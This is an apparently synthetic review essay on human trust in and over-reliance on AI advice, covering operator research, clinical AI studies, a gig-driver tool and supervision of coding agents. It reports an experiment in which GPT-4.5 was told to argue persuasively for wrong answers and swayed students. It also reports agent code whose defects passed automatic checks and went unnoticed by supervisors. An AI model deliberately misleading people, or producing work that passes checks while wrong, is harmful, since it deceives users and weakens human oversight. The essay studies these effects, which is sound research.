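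These experiments are less suited to questions about experienced professionals, long periods of use or serious risk. Most participants know little about the task and leave after one session, and researchers often choose tasks that need no expertise. Some of the experiments that Lai and colleagues surveyed asked people to recommend medicines or recipes to imaginary aliens, so that prior knowledge would give nobody an advantage. Lai and colleagues accept that such tasks are easy for lay people and allow good control, but warn that the results may not apply to real decisions. Tasks with real data can also be odd. Several experiments ask participants to judge whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, a figure that inflation has made less meaningful since the data set usually used was collected.

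Cheap experiments may account for some of the gaps, but how much is again an inference. The designs are well documented, and researchers plausibly tend to ask questions their participants can answer in half an hour. But operator researchers relied heavily on students and simulators, so they faced some of the same limits. The online method probably explains the shortage of long studies better than it explains any difference between the two fields in the use of novices.

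#### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Suresh and colleagues chose to study what people do with information about a model rather than how they respond to seeing it succeed or fail. They thought this would be more useful, and one reason they give is that people outside the laboratory lack prompt feedback. This is direct evidence that late outcomes have influenced at least some of the research.

The operator experiments depended on visible failures, such as those of the pump in Lee and Moray's study. If nobody tells a loan officer that a prediction was wrong, researchers have no visible failure to study.

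In an experiment, however, researchers usually know the right answer and can reveal it. Yu and colleagues revealed it after every glass and asked for a trust rating each time. Each participant worked through 30 glasses with each of four monitors, which were right 100, 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. On a scale adjusted to run from 0 to 1, average trust in the perfect monitor reached the maximum after 13 glasses, while trust in the least accurate fell to as low as 0.33. The participants won and lost only imaginary money, and 20 of the 22 were university students. But the experiment took just 45 minutes, which suggests that researchers can track trust in a decision aid even if outcomes come late in real work, though instant feedback makes the experiment less like that work.

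Field studies are easier where people soon find out how good a prediction was. *Missing Pieces* (2024) reports one in which gig drivers used a decision aid in their ordinary work and repeatedly answered surveys about it. Whether they planned to keep relying on the tool at least as much as before depended on how accurate they thought its estimates were and how accurate their own expectations had been. The researchers also tested whether a driver's trust score helped to predict this, but their statistical model did slightly better without it on a standard measure that penalises unnecessary factors. The drivers reported how much they intended to rely on the tool, which may differ from how much they later did.

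A similar study of college admissions or long-term investment would take years. Researchers can choose to add trust ratings, recruit professionals or read another field's journals, but they can't shorten the wait for these outcomes.

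## Which findings about operators hold when people decide with a model?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much people need to see outcomes to judge a model. They compared people who learned the right answer after each decision with people who did not.

### Losing and regaining trust

In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, students answered the question again and learned whether they were right. The table shows how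 often students adopted the model's answer when it disagreed with theirs.

| Assistant's record | First conversation | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

The groups already differed in the first conversation, before the assistant had a track record, perhaps because true answers are easier to defend. After that, the assistant that was always wrong lost influence. The rise in the fifth conversation probably occurred because the researchers ended with a question that each student had felt unsure about. Even so, students choosing by chance would have ended up with the assistant's answer about 40 per cent of the time, so an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still had some influence.

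Students were good at judging the assistant's performance. On a seven-point scale of how often it said something wrong, they gave the always-wrong assistant an average of 5.6 and the always-right one 3.0. But they thought the assistant was about as likely to have been told to mislead them as to be making mistakes. In Lee and See's terms, they could learn about its performance but not its purpose.

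Later experiments removed the feedback. Jones and colleagues report in their summary of the series that with feedback, people followed consistently right assistants 67 per cent of the time and consistently wrong ones 21 per cent. Without it, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, so a bad record no longer reduced reliance. Like operators, people rely less on a model after it errs, but apparently only if something other than the model reveals the errors. The test was severe because the assistant argued for wrong answers as persuasively as it could. People might notice a model's accidental errors more often.

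None of these assistants improved after a bad start, so the experiments can't show whether trust recovers. Fike and colleagues reviewed six studies of AI advice under risk or conflicting information and found little else on the subject. Only one of the six, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), deliberately introduced AI errors. In that study, trust ratings fell modestly and reliance fell less.

That difference isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone whose estimate of a model's accuracy drops from 90 to 80 per cent should still follow it if they would be right only 60 per cent of the time alone. Researchers could test whether trust recovers by using a sequence of 30 decisions with AI advice, like those in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), and making the model accurate for the second half. With feedback, people might regain trust more fully than the plant operators did, because they would keep seeing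 the model's predictions.

### False alarms and misses

The arithmetic of false alarms and misses is the same for a model that labels scans as for an alarm. It is much less certain that people using a model respond to the two kinds of error as operators do, because few experiments with AI have varied the kind of error while keeping accuracy constant.

Harris, Capiola and colleagues held accuracy constant and varied the type of error in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*. Their 130 online participants watched a model sort pictures into cats and dogs, 15 at a time, and had 18 seconds to correct it. They began with a $5 bonus and lost 25 cents for each picture that ended up wrong. The model always got five pictures wrong and marked them with a yellow border to show low confidence. One group saw errors on cats and dogs that the model should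 have recognised, while the other saw errors on squirrels and other small mammals outside the categories it had learned.

People in the squirrel group felt they better understood how the model worked, but were no more willing to rely on it. They corrected fewer errors, but did so faster. This shows that two models with the same error rate can affect people differently, but it isn't evidence about false alarms and misses.

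Some evidence on missed cases comes from selective prediction, in which a model gives no answer when it is too unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this reduces the harm from automation bias but increases false negatives. People may take a missing prediction as a sign that nothing is wrong, like a pilot who relies on an unlit warning light. Or they may miss more cases because they have lost some correct advice.

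When people decide with a model, trust might help to explain the effects of misses as well as false alarms. Chancey argued that misses do not affect operators' behaviour through trust, because nothing prompts an operator to decide while an alarm is silent. But a scan reader has to decide about every scan, including those the model has labelled clear. To test this directly, researchers could give two groups of readers equally accurate models, one whose errors are mostly marks on healthy tissue and one whose errors are mostly missed tumours. They could then measure trust and record how long readers search the scans labelled clear.

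### Higher stakes

Fike and colleagues reviewed an experiment by Fahnenstich and colleagues (2024) that compared advice from a person with advice from an AI at different levels of risk. At high risk, trust in the AI fell relative to trust in the person, but the risk affected what people said more than what they did. Sato and colleagues found hints that risk raised busy people's trust in a warning light, but the two results are compatible because Sato's participants had no human adviser to turn to. Fike and colleagues also point out that several of the six studies they reviewed only described a risk, so participants had nothing serious to lose.

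For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked important work closely and let the rest through. But some also admitted that they had not always noticed when they stopped checking, so their accounts are weak evidence of how much they checked.

None of this tests the claim from the 2017 alarm experiment that trust explains more of people's behaviour when they have something to lose. To test it, researchers would need to run an experiment with AI advice, vary the consequences of a wrong answer, and measure trust separately from reliance.

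### Other work and too little time

Operators often had several jobs at once, while most people in AI experiments have only one. Specialists have begun to study time pressure. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites two experiments on AI and time pressure in pathology, one about automation bias and one about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what fits one's existing view. But time pressure is only part of workload. Someone reading a scan in a hurry still has to look at it, whereas a pilot who is busy flying may not look at the gauges at all.

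*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its answers become harder to check. If people skip checking because it takes effort, giving them a second task should also make them defer more. Researchers could test this by having people do Dixon and colleagues' joystick task while deciding cases with a model's label.

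### A week of real work

For *Missing Pieces*, Chen and colleagues gave 51 gig drivers in four American cities a tool that suggested which hours to work. It used drivers' past earnings to estimate the pay for each hour of the week, then chose the best-paid hours that a driver had free. Thirty-three drivers finished the study, which required them to use the tool on seven days within two weeks and rate their trust each day on a scale from 1 to 5.

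Trust rose by a little over a tenth of a point a day. It was about half a point higher when drivers thought they had earned at least as much as the tool had estimated. Chen and colleagues call this an effect of perceived accuracy, but by that definition even a driver who earned twice the estimate found the tool accurate. Drivers may have thought better of the tool on days that went well, which would be closer to the outcome bias in Yang and colleagues' picture task.

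The researchers also compared four ways of showing the estimates. Drivers who saw a range, from a pessimistic to an optimistic figure, started with more trust than those who saw a single average (4.18 against 3.34), but the two groups had equal trust by the end. Two other versions, one with daily totals and one with ranges in more cautious wording, had the lowest daily trust ratings. Yet drivers with these versions planned to keep relying on the tool more often than those with the plain version. Here too, lower trust did not mean less reliance, but the reliance measure counted anyone who skipped the next day's survey as no longer relying, so it partly measures dropout. Daily trust may also have risen partly because unhappy drivers left.

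Several drivers said in interviews that the first day or two affected how willing they were to follow the schedule for the rest of the study, which fits the operator finding that early failures have lasting effects. The tool used simple averages, and the researchers played down any connection with AI, so the study is about decision aids in general. It lasted seven days, longer than the usual half-hour online study, but it can't show how trust changes over months or years.

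### Doctors who see wrong advice

The best evidence about professionals comes from medicine, where researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked, and the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

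| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare readings made with good and bad advice, but not readings made without advice, so they don't show how many right answers the radiologists gave up. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made people significantly less accurate than they had been without any. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice also lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove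 the effect.

Real systems may be wrong much less often than the simulated one was. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3 per cent. Rarer errors do less harm in total, but research on operators suggests that people may be more likely to miss each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable, so the mammography figures may not hold elsewhere. For example, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that nobody has yet tested sonographers with deliberately wrong advice while they scan a patient.

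In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used a language model's real answers, which cited medical sources. For each of 16 questions, 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries gave an answer, saw the model's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The published counts imply that the model was right in 87.5 per cent of these decisions, so the doctors would have done even better by following it every time.

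The doctors were fairly good at telling right advice from wrong. They took the model's answer in 64.3 per cent of the cases where only the model was right, and kept their own in 64.6 per cent of the cases where only they were right. Those scores add up to 129, compared with an average of 100 for someone switching at random. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with online participants and hotel reviews, the totals were only about 102 and 108. The tasks were very different, but knowing the subject probably helped the doctors.

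The citations seemed to weaken that judgement. When the doctor was right and the model wrong, doctors who saw no support in the citations kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one citation supported the model kept theirs in only 8 of 23. Because the doctors judged the citations themselves, those who already found the model's answer convincing may have read its citations more generously. To show that the citations changed doctors' minds, researchers would have to randomly attach convincing or unconvincing citations to the same answers.

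*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* compares two earlier studies of readers and points out that junior doctors have both the most to gain and the most to lose from AI. In one study, the most junior readers improved most with AI. In the other, the mammography experiment, the least experienced readers were the worst at resisting wrong suggestions. Among professionals, experience reduces over-reliance without removing it, just as experienced pilots still missed the failures of a reliable system. Of all the operator findings, this one perhaps has the firmest support here.

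### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as writing and running a program. The person in charge can inspect the work, ask for changes or take over, so their position is again much like an operator's.

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people who knew Python supervised a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a defect that the checks missed. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

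Participants readily noticed the defects that failed the checks, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 that passed them. In alarm terms, the defects that passed were misses, and people mostly relied on the checks' silence even though they knew its limits. They rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they fixed a defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), although some of that time must have gone on the repair.

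Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The share of defects fixed also rose from 28 per cent in the first three tasks to 51 per cent in the last three. Participants had seen how their first solutions turned out before they began the last three tasks. This feedback may have made them more careful, but practice could also explain the rise.

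The experiment also tested whether a visible failure makes people check more closely afterwards. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The first count should probably be 13, which would fit both the reported overall rate and one of the significance tests. The researchers suggest that people check more closely after a failure, but only briefly. That would match the drivers in Ulm, whose trust usually recovered after one uneventful manoeuvre.

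But detection fell to 9 per cent. If the extra care had merely worn off, detection should have returned to about 39 per cent, the rate for silent defects that came before any visible failure in the round. Only six people were in that group, so some of the drop is probably chance.

Some people check an agent less once they trust it, as Muir and Moray's operators did with their pump. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another watched videos while the agent worked. However, a pump shows its pressure on a gauge, while an agent's finished work can look right and pass its checks but still be wrong.

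Involving people while an agent works may help them catch its errors. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent that breaks its work into steps, each of which the user can inspect and change. Sixteen people tried both this agent and an ordinary one. With the step-by-step agent, they caught errors that, according to the researchers, a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed. Improving the reports people read afterwards has helped less. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they read a log of an agent's steps. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. However, an agent that needs constant attention saves its user less work.

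### When can a study say that people relied too much?

Nearly all of these experiments count some reliance as wrong, so they need a standard for what people should have done. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that many studies have no such standard. They say researchers can call a decision bad only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out a better one from the information provided. To do so, participants need to know what might be true, what they can choose, how each choice is scored under each possibility, and how the information relates to the truth.

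In one imaginary experiment, people see a model's prediction of whether a flight will be late and decide whether to book it. They lose the same amount for booking a late flight as for turning down a punctual one, so they should book whenever the chance of a delay is below 50 per cent. They know that the model is 80 per cent accurate, but not how common delays are.

Suppose the model is right about 80 per cent of late flights and 80 per cent of on-time ones. If half of all flights are late, 80 per cent of the delays it predicts will happen, and people should follow its predictions. If one flight in ten is late, only 31 per cent will happen (0.08 ÷ 0.26), and people should book despite a predicted delay. Participants who don't know how often flights are late can't tell whether to follow the model, so it would be unfair to call them over-reliant for guessing wrong.

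Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition to justify such conclusions. The others can still show that a model improved decisions, if people with the model do better than a randomly chosen group without it, but they cannot show that either group decided badly. Guo and colleagues' benchmark follows this approach.

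Benk and Sokol think calibration works only for decisions that someone has already defined. They argue that it needs a known right answer and a fixed standard, but people often work out what they want while deciding, and an AI may change what they want. Calibration also takes the options as given, though finding them may be the hardest part. In decision theory, a problem that meets these conditions is called a small world, and one with unknown outcomes or unsettled goals is called a large world.

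They accept Hullman and colleagues' finding that studies often leave the decision undefined, and take it as support for their own view. But they reject the conclusion that such studies can only describe what people do. They would judge a decision by how well the person framed the problem and chose a way to tackle it, though they offer no measure for this. They also admit that most people would find it absurd to call a hiker's choice successful when it ended in a head injury.

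Hullman and colleagues are right about tasks that have a checkable answer and agreement on how serious each kind of error is, such as judging whether a hotel review is genuine. Reading a mammogram also qualifies if a biopsy later settles the diagnosis and doctors agree how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy. A study of such a task that leaves out the seriousness of the errors or the base rate has a fault its designers could have fixed. Benk and Sokol are right about choices such as which career to take up, or whether a longer life is worth a treatment's side effects. A researcher could make up a score for these choices, but a participant who ignored it might still be deciding well.

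Many tasks contain both kinds of question. The gig drivers could check whether an hour paid what the tool had estimated, but they could not tell from earnings alone whether they should have worked it. One driver in that study's pilot interviews cared more about meeting people than about reaching an earnings goal. Supervising an agent raises the same difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues could count defects because a written brief specified what the code had to do, but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports that users' ideas of a correct result were subjective and changed as they worked.
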